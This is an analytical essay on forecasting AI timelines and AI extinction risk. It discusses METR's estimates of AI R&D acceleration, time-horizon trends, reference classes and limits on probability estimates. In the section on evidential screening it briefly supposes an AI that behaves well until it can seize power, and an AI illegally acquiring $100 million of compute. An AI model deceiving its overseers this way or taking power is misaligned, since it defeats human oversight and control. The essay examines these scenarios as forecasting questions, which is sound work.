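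A 1.7-fold speed-up requires a lot of automation, because AI can take over research work but does not directly give a company more chips, and researchers find the easiest ideas first. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) compares this to the Manhattan Project, where physicists who thought twice as fast would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time. In the most favourable case Kwa modelled, research output rises with labour to the power 0.35, so a 1.7-fold increase takes about 4.5 times as much labour. AIs would have to be doing about 78% of the tasks, whereas Kwa had put the share in January 2026 at between 25% and 50%. So either automation advanced very fast during 2026, or labour matters more than Kwa assumed, or METR's estimate is too high.

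METR's estimate of the acceleration might well be too high. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4-fold if models from other companies are included. If AI caused 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration, its own contribution would be about 1.3-fold. This is at the top of the 1.15 to 1.3 range that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz adds that anyone looking only at public models could see a single jump in ability, while the unreleased models indicate a lasting change of pace.

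Outsiders also can't check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

How far a forecaster should move depends on how much they trusted the old model and how much they trust METR. Suppose the model's 4% was a fair starting point. Suppose also, using invented figures, that METR would report a doubling 60% of the time if AI's contribution was 1.7-fold or more, and 5% of the time if it was smaller. The chance of a speed-up that large then rises to (0.04 × 0.6) / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.05), or one in three. If METR would make such a mistake only 2% of the time, the chance rises to 56%. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs that matched 1.7, they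 in effect treated the figure as certain, and their median of February 2027 came from combinations of parameters that were very unlikely under their own model. Most of their simpler extrapolations also pointed to 2027 without relying on those runs, which strengthens their case for that year.

The surprise counts against the model's numbers. A forecaster who gives an event less than a 4% chance and sees it happen within three months has probably misunderstood something, and Lifland and colleagues could not say with confidence what. It is also awkward that the estimate they had lowered in December 2025 was the one for AI's help to researchers. Allowing for research getting harder had corrected a real mistake, so the new error presumably lay elsewhere.

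The result is more favourable to the broader method. Yudkowsky's central claim was that AI would begin to speed up its own development, and if METR is even roughly right, this has started. Forecasters whose model includes this feedback can update their forecast when the feedback is measured, as Lifland and colleagues did within a week. The same measurement would not have changed Davidson's calendar-year calculation. But a forecast that can be updated may still be inaccurate. If the November version is right, a forecaster who had acted on the August one would have planned for the wrong year.

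Some well-informed readers revised their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that others were overreacting. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged from METR's report that Anthropic had passed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra wrote that if such acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Six years earlier, Cotra's model had implied a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2050.

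### Kokotajlo and Erdil

People who reason from mechanisms can still disagree widely. In late November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

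Erdil traced the gap to one causal claim, the *software-only singularity*. Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, and its AIs find ways to use both more efficiently, which produces better AIs, which find further improvements. If this loop continues through many powers of ten before it fizzles out, the company might make ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thought there was a 10–20% chance of this in the next three years, and that there was too little evidence to justify high confidence in it.

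Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. Once it does, he thinks progress will more likely than not accelerate a great deal. He expects the limitations of current systems, such as needing far more data than people do to learn the same thing, to disappear fairly quickly as progress accelerates.

The first part matters less to their disagreement than it seems to. Someone could expect AI to do all the research by 2028 and still agree with Erdil, if they thought each new improvement would then take longer to find. In the terms of the AI Futures Model, their disagreement is about whether *m* is greater than *β*, and how far good ideas can make up for a shortage of chips. The December 2025 model's results were closer to Erdil's view on whether *m* is greater than *β*, since taste improved fast enough in only 38% of its runs. But the model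 also included growth in the supply of chips, which a software-only singularity excludes by definition.

METR's report doesn't settle this. METR measured a company that was still adding chips, so the report shows how much AI helps when computing power is growing, but the dispute is about what happens when it isn't. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That favours Kokotajlo in the short run, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A better test would measure how fast software improves at a company whose supply of chips has stopped growing.

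They also differ about data. If AIs need more experience of the real world to become generally capable, faster research alone can't produce it. Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, discusses a version of this objection in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Cindy Wu had argued that most of the work in building AGI lies in turning vague goals into measurable ones and gathering training data, and that Patel had assumed AI would do this. Patel answered that AI research already has good measures that don't depend on a particular method, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen.

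Patel cited a study he had done with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. They compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate it artificially. AI researchers do this work without expertise in other fields, so AIs that can do AI research could presumably do it too.

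The study weakens the objection for training on text, because there is plenty of text to filter. It is less relevant to skills that people learn on the job, most of which nobody has written down. Patel himself says that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't replace his video editor. Kokotajlo's third step requires faster research to close that gap, which nobody has yet seen happen.

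For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AIs that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. But even Erdil gives much higher odds than the base-rate forecasters. He puts a 20% chance on something harder than AGI in little more than two years, whereas the updated version of Davidson's calendar-year calculation gives AGI only a 2.6% chance by 2036.

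## The case for extrapolating AI's own trends

In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper accused many thinkers of mistaking trends for laws. A law holds wherever its conditions are met, while a trend, such as the growth of the world's population, is only what has been happening at a particular time and place. Popper warned that even a trend that had lasted for centuries could change within a decade. He had no objection to studying trends or looking for their causes, but he complained that people extend a trend as if it depended on no conditions, because they fail to imagine those conditions changing.

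Extrapolating AI's own trends shares features with both camps but belongs to neither. It is statistical, like base-rate forecasting, but it uses data about AI rather than other cases. It considers only the single case, as Kokotajlo and Erdil do, but a forecaster can extend a trend line without first deciding whether research gets harder faster than AIs get better at it. Skipping that question is convenient, but it also leaves the method more exposed to Popper's warning than the other two approaches.

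### Tasks measured in human hours

Most AI benchmarks are hard to extrapolate from. Scores stop at 100%, and *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can forecast how future AIs will score on tests that are hard enough for them, because those tests don't exist yet. METR's solution was to measure every task in the same unit, the time it takes a human expert. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting measure the *50% time horizon*.

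METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. An AI agent then gets the same instructions and makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

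*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes people time *t*, and *b* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half whatever *b* is, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. For an 80% chance, (*t*/*h*)^*b* must be ¼. If *b* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them much faster. An agent's chance of success can also differ greatly from one two-hour task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

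In the autumn of 2025 the best models had horizons of roughly three hours. A horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, is about 56 times as long, which takes 5.8 doublings. If the horizon doubles every seven months, AI will reach a working month in about 41 months, in early 2029. If it doubles every four months, that will take about 23 months, until the autumn of 2027.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Starting from a 40-hour week, models need only two more doublings to reach a working month, which would take about seven months at the recent pace and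 14 at the old one. The choice of trend therefore matters less for that target than it used to, but it still matters for a working year of 2,000 hours, which is 20 months away on the recent trend and more than three years away on the old one.

### Seven months or four

Both rates come from the same series. In January, METR (2026) replaced its 170 tasks with a revised set of 228 and calculated the doubling time from three starting points.

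| Models released | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old estimates for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The choice of tasks affects the trend. With the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line steeper. Errors in the human experts' times affect the doubling time less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with different treatments of the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error in those times could still make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, the whole line moves up but its slope stays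 the same. ErnestScribbler could not test whether the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled, which would change the slope.

Some of the apparent speed-up could also come from measuring tasks by how long they take people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for AIs, tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult than tasks that take them two minutes. Beyond that range, each doubling of the human time adds about the same amount of difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in February 2025, so a trend measured between them includes an easy stretch. But this can't explain all of the speed-up. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes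 nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is a doubling every 3.7 months, entirely above the easy range.

Early in 2025, forecasters had little of this evidence. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls that nobody could tell whether the faster pace since 2024 would last or revert to the older one, and that his own forecasts were often halfway between the two. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, faced the same choice a year later. The long trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Cotra raised the forecast to 24 hours because the recent trend might be faster. Five weeks after Cotra published that forecast, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours.

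Few causal explanations imply that progress will settle midway between the two trends, so averaging them produces an odd forecast, even if it is a reasonable response to ignorance. A better way to choose is to ask what changed in 2024. One likely answer is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training rewards it for correct solutions. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits it with driving the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. If reinforcement learning fully explains the faster trend, that trend should end, because a company can raise reinforcement learning from 1% of its training computation to 50% only once, for a fiftyfold increase on top of its normal growth. If AI's contribution to AI research is now driving progress instead, the faster trend should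 continue or accelerate.

Both explanations fit the data from 2024 and 2025. The faster trend held through 2026, but that doesn't show which explanation was right, since the effect of reinforcement learning may have taken longer to run out. The data also don't show whether the curve will level off. METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It did not use an S-shaped curve, because the early part of one looks exponential and small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. A forecaster who expects a ceiling needs some other reason for it, such as a limit on chips or training data.

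### The record of fifty-three technologies

There is better evidence that trends in general can be trusted. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected yearly costs for technologies ranging from transistors and solar panels to polystyrene and Japanese beer. For each point in the past, they used only the previous few years of data to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. They made more than 6,000 such forecasts for 53 technologies and compared them with the actual costs.

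Their model is a *random walk with drift*:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

Here *y* is the logarithm of the cost, *μ* is its average yearly change and *n* is a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so if the price of solar panels falls unusually far one year, the next forecast starts from the new price instead of returning to the old line. People more commonly fit a straight line through all the points, which assumes that the price will return to that line.

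From this Farmer and Lafond derived how large the errors should be. Suppose a forecaster estimates the trend from *m* yearly changes and extends it *τ* years ahead. The average squared error, as a multiple of the variance of a single year's shock, is

(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first *τ* is there because shocks accumulate. The *τ*²/*m* comes from small errors in estimating the slope, which grow with the forecast horizon and shrink with more data. The fraction in front accounts for the forecaster also having to estimate the size of the shocks. With five yearly changes of data, a forecast for ten years ahead has an average squared error of 2 × (10 + 20) = 60. With 16, the figure is about 19. The square roots of these figures give typical errors of 7.7 and 4.3 times an ordinary year's shock.

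The real squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implied, because good years tended to follow good years. Farmer and Lafond added one number to the formula to allow for this, the same for every technology, and the predicted errors then matched the real ones well at almost every forecast distance. The match is a little less impressive because they chose that number to fit the errors, but a single number could easily have failed to fit 20 distances at once.

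This is a partial answer to Popper. He was right that any trend can break, and several in the data clearly did, but Farmer and Lafond found that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. They also didn't need to know why each technology was getting cheaper. In effect, they turned trends into a reference class, so someone who extends the price of solar panels to 2030 can look up how far other trends strayed over the same distance. Farmer and Lafond did this in 2013 prices and estimated about a 5% chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

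Extrapolating trends has also done well against expert forecasts. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked past forecasts for six energy technologies against costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from experts, and others came from simple models that extended the fall in cost over time (Moore's law) or with the amount installed (Wright's law). The models' ranges included the real cost more often, and their central estimates were closer to it. Both methods underestimated progress for almost every technology. For 2030, the experts mostly gave narrower ranges than the models, which is hard to justify given their record. However, six technologies from one industry are a small sample, and CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* notes that emerging technologies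 often have no data to extrapolate, which leaves only expert opinion.

This record may support a forecast about AI less than it appears to. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no clear fall, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. They judged this from the whole series, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Their results therefore cover only technologies whose costs did turn out to fall. Similarly, people may have chosen to study AI's time horizon because it was rising so fast.

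AI is also improving faster than any technology in the reference class. The fastest-improving of those was DNA sequencing, where a dollar bought about 2.3 times as much each year. AI's time horizon grows 3.3-fold a year if it doubles every seven months and eightfold if it doubles every four. The comparison is loose because task length and cost are different kinds of quantity. But Farmer and Lafond found that the technologies that improved fastest also departed most from their trends, so an error range taken from a slower-improving technology such as polystyrene would be far too narrow for AI.

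Their results also would not have helped anyone choose between METR's two trends. In their tests, forecasts kept improving as they used more years of data, up to 16 years, the longest record tried in the main comparison. A forecaster who followed the rule of using all the available data in early 2025 would have used METR's whole series since 2019 and picked the seven-month doubling, which proved too slow. The rule is sensible for a technology nobody knows much about. To depart from it, a forecaster needed a reason to think that something had changed in 2024, and that reason had to come from knowing how AI companies train their models.

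### Running out of hard tasks

Farmer and Lafond could measure a product's cost in dollars for as long as people kept buying it. A time horizon can be any number of hours, but it is harder to keep measuring because the tasks in any set have a maximum length. Once an agent succeeds at nearly all of them, there are too few failures to show where its success rate would drop to 50%. In METR's revised set, only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or longer, and people had timed just five of those, while the other times were estimates. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

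METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra. The top of that range is about 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or more than 14 months of progress on the four-month doubling trend, so METR could not place the newest model on the trend line to within a year. Other measures have the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, which tests what the model can do without writing out its reasoning, found that the model scored at least 98% on ten of 37 benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5, and that the fitted curve was becoming less appropriate as a result.

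METR's November update helps by adding much longer tasks. But timing a month-long task properly takes someone a month of work, and a reliable average requires several people to do it. With the horizon doubling every 3.6 months, METR will probably have to rely more and more on estimated times for the longest tasks, which matter most to the forecast.

### From tasks to the economy

METR says that an AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of anyone's job. It bases the length of a task on how long it takes people who, like new hires, have none of an experienced employee's background. The tasks come from a few technical fields, and a computer can mark most of them, whereas real jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. AIs do worse on messier tasks, and in a follow-up study their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead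 of running automatic checks.

The November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models marked philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure this gap with data on AI's performance in real work at OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the 80% horizon that forecasters would infer from benchmarks was 33 times as long as the one at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. The benchmark figures were converted from a different index of AI ability, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone, so the true ratios could be much smaller.

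Even a large ratio need not ruin the forecast if it stays constant. If AI's horizon on real work is always a thirty-third of its horizon on benchmarks, it is five doublings behind, and on the four-month trend it will reach any given length 20 months later. A growing ratio would be more damaging, because the horizon on real work would then be rising more slowly than the benchmark trend. Naam argues that the ratio is growing, since OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. Naam is measuring the right thing, but four months at one company is a very short record, and by Farmer and Lafond's formula a slope estimated from so little data is almost useless for forecasting the next few years.

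Transformative AI is even harder to forecast from such a trend, because it is defined by its effects on society, and those effects don't begin at any particular task length. Horizons rose from a few minutes to many hours between 2023 and 2026, yet Todd notes that AI has not had a large effect on GDP or employment so far. A forecaster could instead extrapolate an economic measure such as revenue. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $100 billion a year by July 2026, sooner than superforecasters expected. That is less than a thousandth of the world economy, so the trend would have to continue a very long way. Farmer and Lafond's early work also suggested that a technology's output is more likely than its cost to stray from an exponential.

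Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who took such graphs seriously predicted AI's abilities well, but that the same graphs don't help predict politics, the economy or culture. One of Nardo's examples is whether tensions over Taiwan will disrupt the chip supply. METR's trend depends partly on that supply, so anyone who extends the line to 2029 is also guessing about Taiwan.

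## The case that neither method gives a usable probability

Every forecast so far has been a number, such as a 2.6% chance of AGI by 2036 or a median date in late 2032. Some critics argue that such numbers are arbitrary for an event without precedent, because another forecaster who reasoned just as carefully from the same evidence could have reached a very different one. Most of these critics are addressing estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, and their arguments apply less well to forecasts of when AI will reach a given ability.

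### One case, many classes

Any single case belongs to many classes, and an outcome can be common in one and rare in another. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among these classes the *reference class problem*. In an example from Coffa's *Hempel's ambiguity* (1974), Jones is a Texan philosopher, most Texans are millionaires, and most philosophers are not. Both statistics are true, but the first makes it likely that Jones is a millionaire and the second makes it unlikely.

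Hempel recalls in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* that he noticed the problem in 1945 and asked Carnap about it. Carnap answered that such puzzles arise when people reason from only part of their evidence. Using all the evidence is good advice, but it isn't a method for combining it, so Hempel looked for a more practical rule.

Hempel (1968), in *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation*, illustrates the rule with malaria. Suppose that 90% of people infected with the parasite fall ill, but 95% of people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene do not. A man called Jones is infected and has the gene. If he fell ill, someone could cite the first figure to explain it, and if he stayed healthy, they could cite the second. Hempel thought that someone who could explain either outcome this way had not really explained the one that happened.

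His *requirement of maximal specificity* rules this out. An explanation may use a rate *p*(*G*, *F*) = *r* only if the known laws also give *p*(*G*, *F*₁) = *r* for every narrower class *F*₁ in which the known facts place the case. If 95% of infected people with the gene stay healthy, the 90% figure fails the requirement because this narrower class has a different rate. An explanation can leave out details that don't change the rate. Among people with the gene, infection doesn't change it, so the explanation only has to mention the gene.

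Hempel's requirement is about explaining an event, which in 1968 he separated from how strongly to expect one. For predictions about a single case, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach had proposed the related rule of using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For a particular flight, that class might be the same airline's flights in similar weather.

Reichenbach's rule of using the narrowest class with reliable statistics doesn't help with the Texan philosopher if nobody has counted Texan philosophers, because neither Texans nor philosophers are a subgroup of the other. Even with good statistics, one more fact can reverse the answer. In one of Hempel's illustrations, an outcome has a probability of 99.99% in one class and 0.01% in a second. Its probability is 99.97% among cases that belong to both, but 0.002% among those that also belong to a third. Dray's logician had a similar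 problem when he kept adding conditions to a law until it covered only Louis XIV.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem affects all the main theories of probability, including those that treat a probability as a person's degree of belief rather than a frequency. If the belief only has to be consistent, it is hard to see why anyone should act on it. If evidence also has to constrain it, the person must decide which evidence is relevant, which again means choosing a reference class. Hájek's own view was that every probability is conditional on some description of the case, so there is no single true probability, but a forecaster still has to choose a description. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly concludes that the hard part is working out which objective considerations should constrain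 a person's beliefs.

The reference class problem matters less to someone who makes many predictions at once. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can then keep it small, although they can't solve it for any individual case. An insurer can misjudge particular drivers and stay in business if its prices are about right overall. Errors can't average out this way for an event that will happen at most once.

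### From one in 10,000 to one in six

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried many classes on a single question, the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction. The survey, from 2023, includes these estimates of the risk over fifty years:

| Reference class | What it counts | Range of estimates | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Other species that died out, such as large animals after humans arrived | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
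| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Human extinctions so far, which is none | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Serious defects, such as those that lead to recalls of cars and drugs | almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Critical incidents, extrapolated to one that kills 8 billion people | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Other alleged threats to humanity | Asteroids, supernovas, bioterrorism and others | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

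Depending on how one interprets and combines the reference classes, the estimated chance of extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a factor of about 1,700.

The estimates also vary widely within a single class. For past inventions, Freitas-Groff used a variant of Laplace's rule that starts with half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary survival. If *n* threatening inventions have appeared and none has killed everyone, the chance that the next one will is 0.5/(*n* + 1). From the same history, someone who groups the inventions into seven categories gets about 6%, while someone who counts 80 inventions separately gets about 0.6%. These figures are close to the two ends of Freitas-Groff's range.

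Reichenbach's rule is to use the narrowest reference class that has reliable statistics, but it doesn't settle which class to use here. Superhuman AI would resemble a new species because it would be more capable than what came before, and a car because a company would design, test and sell it. Neither class contains the other, and nobody has statistics on intelligent products that outperform their makers.

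Critics call this kind of exercise "reference-class tennis", because each side keeps responding with a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the survey shows which comparison a person has to accept to reach a high or low number. The high estimates, for example, depend heavily on what humans did to other animals. This is a sensible use of the survey, but whether AI would harm people in the way that humans harmed mammoths is a question about causes, and it can't be answered from the frequency of past extinctions.

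### No class, no theory

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) reject reference classes such as animal extinctions and past industrial accidents, which they think are no evidence of whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only with past cases, a reliable theory, or the forecaster's own judgement and record, and that none of these works for extinction by AI.

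The lack of past cases would not matter if there were a good enough theory. No one has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe for humanity, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept that scientists can estimate the risk. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, which show how frequency falls as size increases, so they can extrapolate to larger asteroids. Data from nuclear tests and some physics indicate how much energy an impact would need to throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Scientists can then estimate the risk of catastrophe as the frequency of impacts above that energy.

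Both steps work because asteroids are a purely physical system. The future of AI depends on technical discoveries and on how governments and companies behave, and no comparable theory covers those. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the models that use the amount of computing the brain does to estimate how much AGI needs. They consider these models' assumptions much shakier than those about asteroids, and they point out that such models don't address loss of control.

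That leaves judgement. Late in 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to change each other's minds about existential risks. Their estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 stayed far apart:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

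Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer. One idea was that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone. Averaging the answers wouldn't help if the participants had similar biases. Narayanan and Kapoor think they probably did, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

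Although Narayanan and Kapoor have no objection to such forecasts as research, they object to governments using them to restrict what people can do, because a government owes its citizens reasons they can examine. The numbers are also easy to misread. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI-caused doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone a techno-optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower.

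Their case is strong against anyone who presents 3% as a measurement, but weaker as a claim that past cases and theory have nothing to offer, since they admit that the lack of a reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind". The difficulty of estimating the risk also counts against their own conclusions. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and a reader commenting under the essay asks how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk.

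### A hundred million forecasts

A good track record could in principle justify a forecaster's unexplained judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it can't do so for rare risks, because nobody would notice if a forecaster consistently exaggerated them.

They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict different sets of events. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F reports them exactly. G does too, but never goes below 1%, so G's forecast for a one-in-a-million event is 10,000 times too high. They then ask how many forecasts it would take for F to come out ahead with 95% confidence.

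The answer depends on how one scores them. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. G's minimum, *ε*, is 0.01.

1. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below *ε*, which are a fraction *ε* of the total.
2. On those events, F's average advantage is roughly proportional to *ε*, so over all events it is proportional to *ε*².
3. Luck makes individual scores vary, with a variance of about 0.1. Over *N* forecasts, the luck in the average score is about √(0.1/*N*).
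4. For the advantage to stand out, √(0.1/*N*) must be well below *ε*², which makes *N* of the order of 1/*ε*⁴, or 100 million.

The Brier score, which uses the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, is even less sensitive. F's advantage shrinks to about *ε*³, and the number of forecasts needed rises to 1/*ε*⁶, or a trillion.

The arithmetic is correct, but the test is very weak because F and G answer different questions, so nearly all the luck comes from events on which both are perfect. A judge could look only at the events to which a forecaster gave 1%. If that figure was accurate, the chance that none of 300 independent events would happen is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. After about 300 forecasts, the judge would therefore have reason to suspect a forecaster who kept giving 1% to one-in-a-million events. G's exaggerations are milder on average, because the true probabilities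 of those events average half a percent, but the judge could probably detect them after a couple of thousand forecasts.

We can therefore detect whether forecasters exaggerate rare risks if there are enough such risks to ask about and the answers come soon. But such a test can't show that skill at estimating the chance of, say, a dam failure or a coup carries over to extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point with a forecaster who is excellent at calling elections and then announces that aliens will land within a year. The forecaster's record on elections gives us no reason to believe the prediction about aliens. This is the reference class problem again, applied to the forecaster instead of the event, and it is a more serious objection than the hundred million.

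### When the evidence fits every theory

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from February 2026, argues that even a perfect reasoner would have this trouble. It calls a probability *canonical* if all reasonable scientific frameworks would give about the same figure from the available evidence. The risk from asteroids is canonical, because new observations of orbits bring everyone's estimates closer together.

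A reasoner should update the odds between two theories by multiplying them by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the new evidence is on one theory than on the other. Suppose one theory holds that AI will stay safe and another that it will eventually kill everyone without much warning. Both predict that next year will pass without a catastrophe, so a year without one has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely changes the odds. The essay calls this *evidential screening*.

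The result then depends on the starting odds. A standard way to set these is to favour simpler theories, halving the probability for each extra bit (binary digit) needed to state the theory. But a theory's length depends on the language used to state it. The essay contrasts Yudkowsky's comparison of AGI to an approaching asteroid with Bostrom's recent comparison of building AGI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. A disaster that is simple to describe in terms of the asteroid may need a long and clumsy description in terms of the surgery.

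A small difference in length has a large effect on the odds. Suppose the disaster theory is ten bits shorter than its rival in one language and ten bits longer in another. Its starting odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour in the first language and 1,024 to 1 against in the second. If the disaster theory implies a 90% chance of extinction and its rival implies 1%, a reasoner who averages over both gets about 90% in the first language and about 1% in the second. The length of a program that translates between the languages limits how far apart the answers can be, but that limit may be very loose.

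New evidence can even push people further apart by making each more confident in the view they already had. When an AI finds many unknown security flaws in software, someone who thinks in terms of the asteroid may conclude that AI is advancing faster than humans can control it. Someone who thinks in terms of the surgery may see a useful warning that will prompt governments to act.

The mathematical result assumes that the evidence fits both theories equally well, which depends on the theories. According to the essay, a thousand years of safe AI would not shift the starting odds, but that is true only of theories that predict a very long calm. If a theory gives a 10% risk every year, ten quiet years are only 35% likely (0.9¹⁰), so a quiet decade would shift the odds by a factor of almost 3 in favour of a theory of no risk. However, some of the best-known theories of AI disaster do predict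 calm, since an AI that intended to seize power would have good reason to behave well until it could succeed.

Many writers define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The essay separately argues that no finite simulation can confirm that a loss is permanent, because a recovery might still come later. This argument doesn't affect a forecast of extinction by 2070, which someone could check in a simulated history by counting the survivors in that year.

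As a remedy, the essay proposes that rival camps agree on events that would have to come before a catastrophe, such as an AI illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources. They would also have to agree beforehand on which way such an event should move their estimates. The absence of the event would then also be evidence.

### Separating ignorance from chance

There are alternatives to a single probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) recommends a method from the 1970s that separates randomness from ignorance.

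Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, and one has a star while two are blank. You could put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, since one of the three sides you have seen has a star. But you have evidence for only one star among the six sides, which Lohn calls a *Belief* of 1/6. Two sides are blank, so at most four could have stars, which makes the *Plausibility* of a star 4/6. The gap between the two comes from the three sides you haven't seen.

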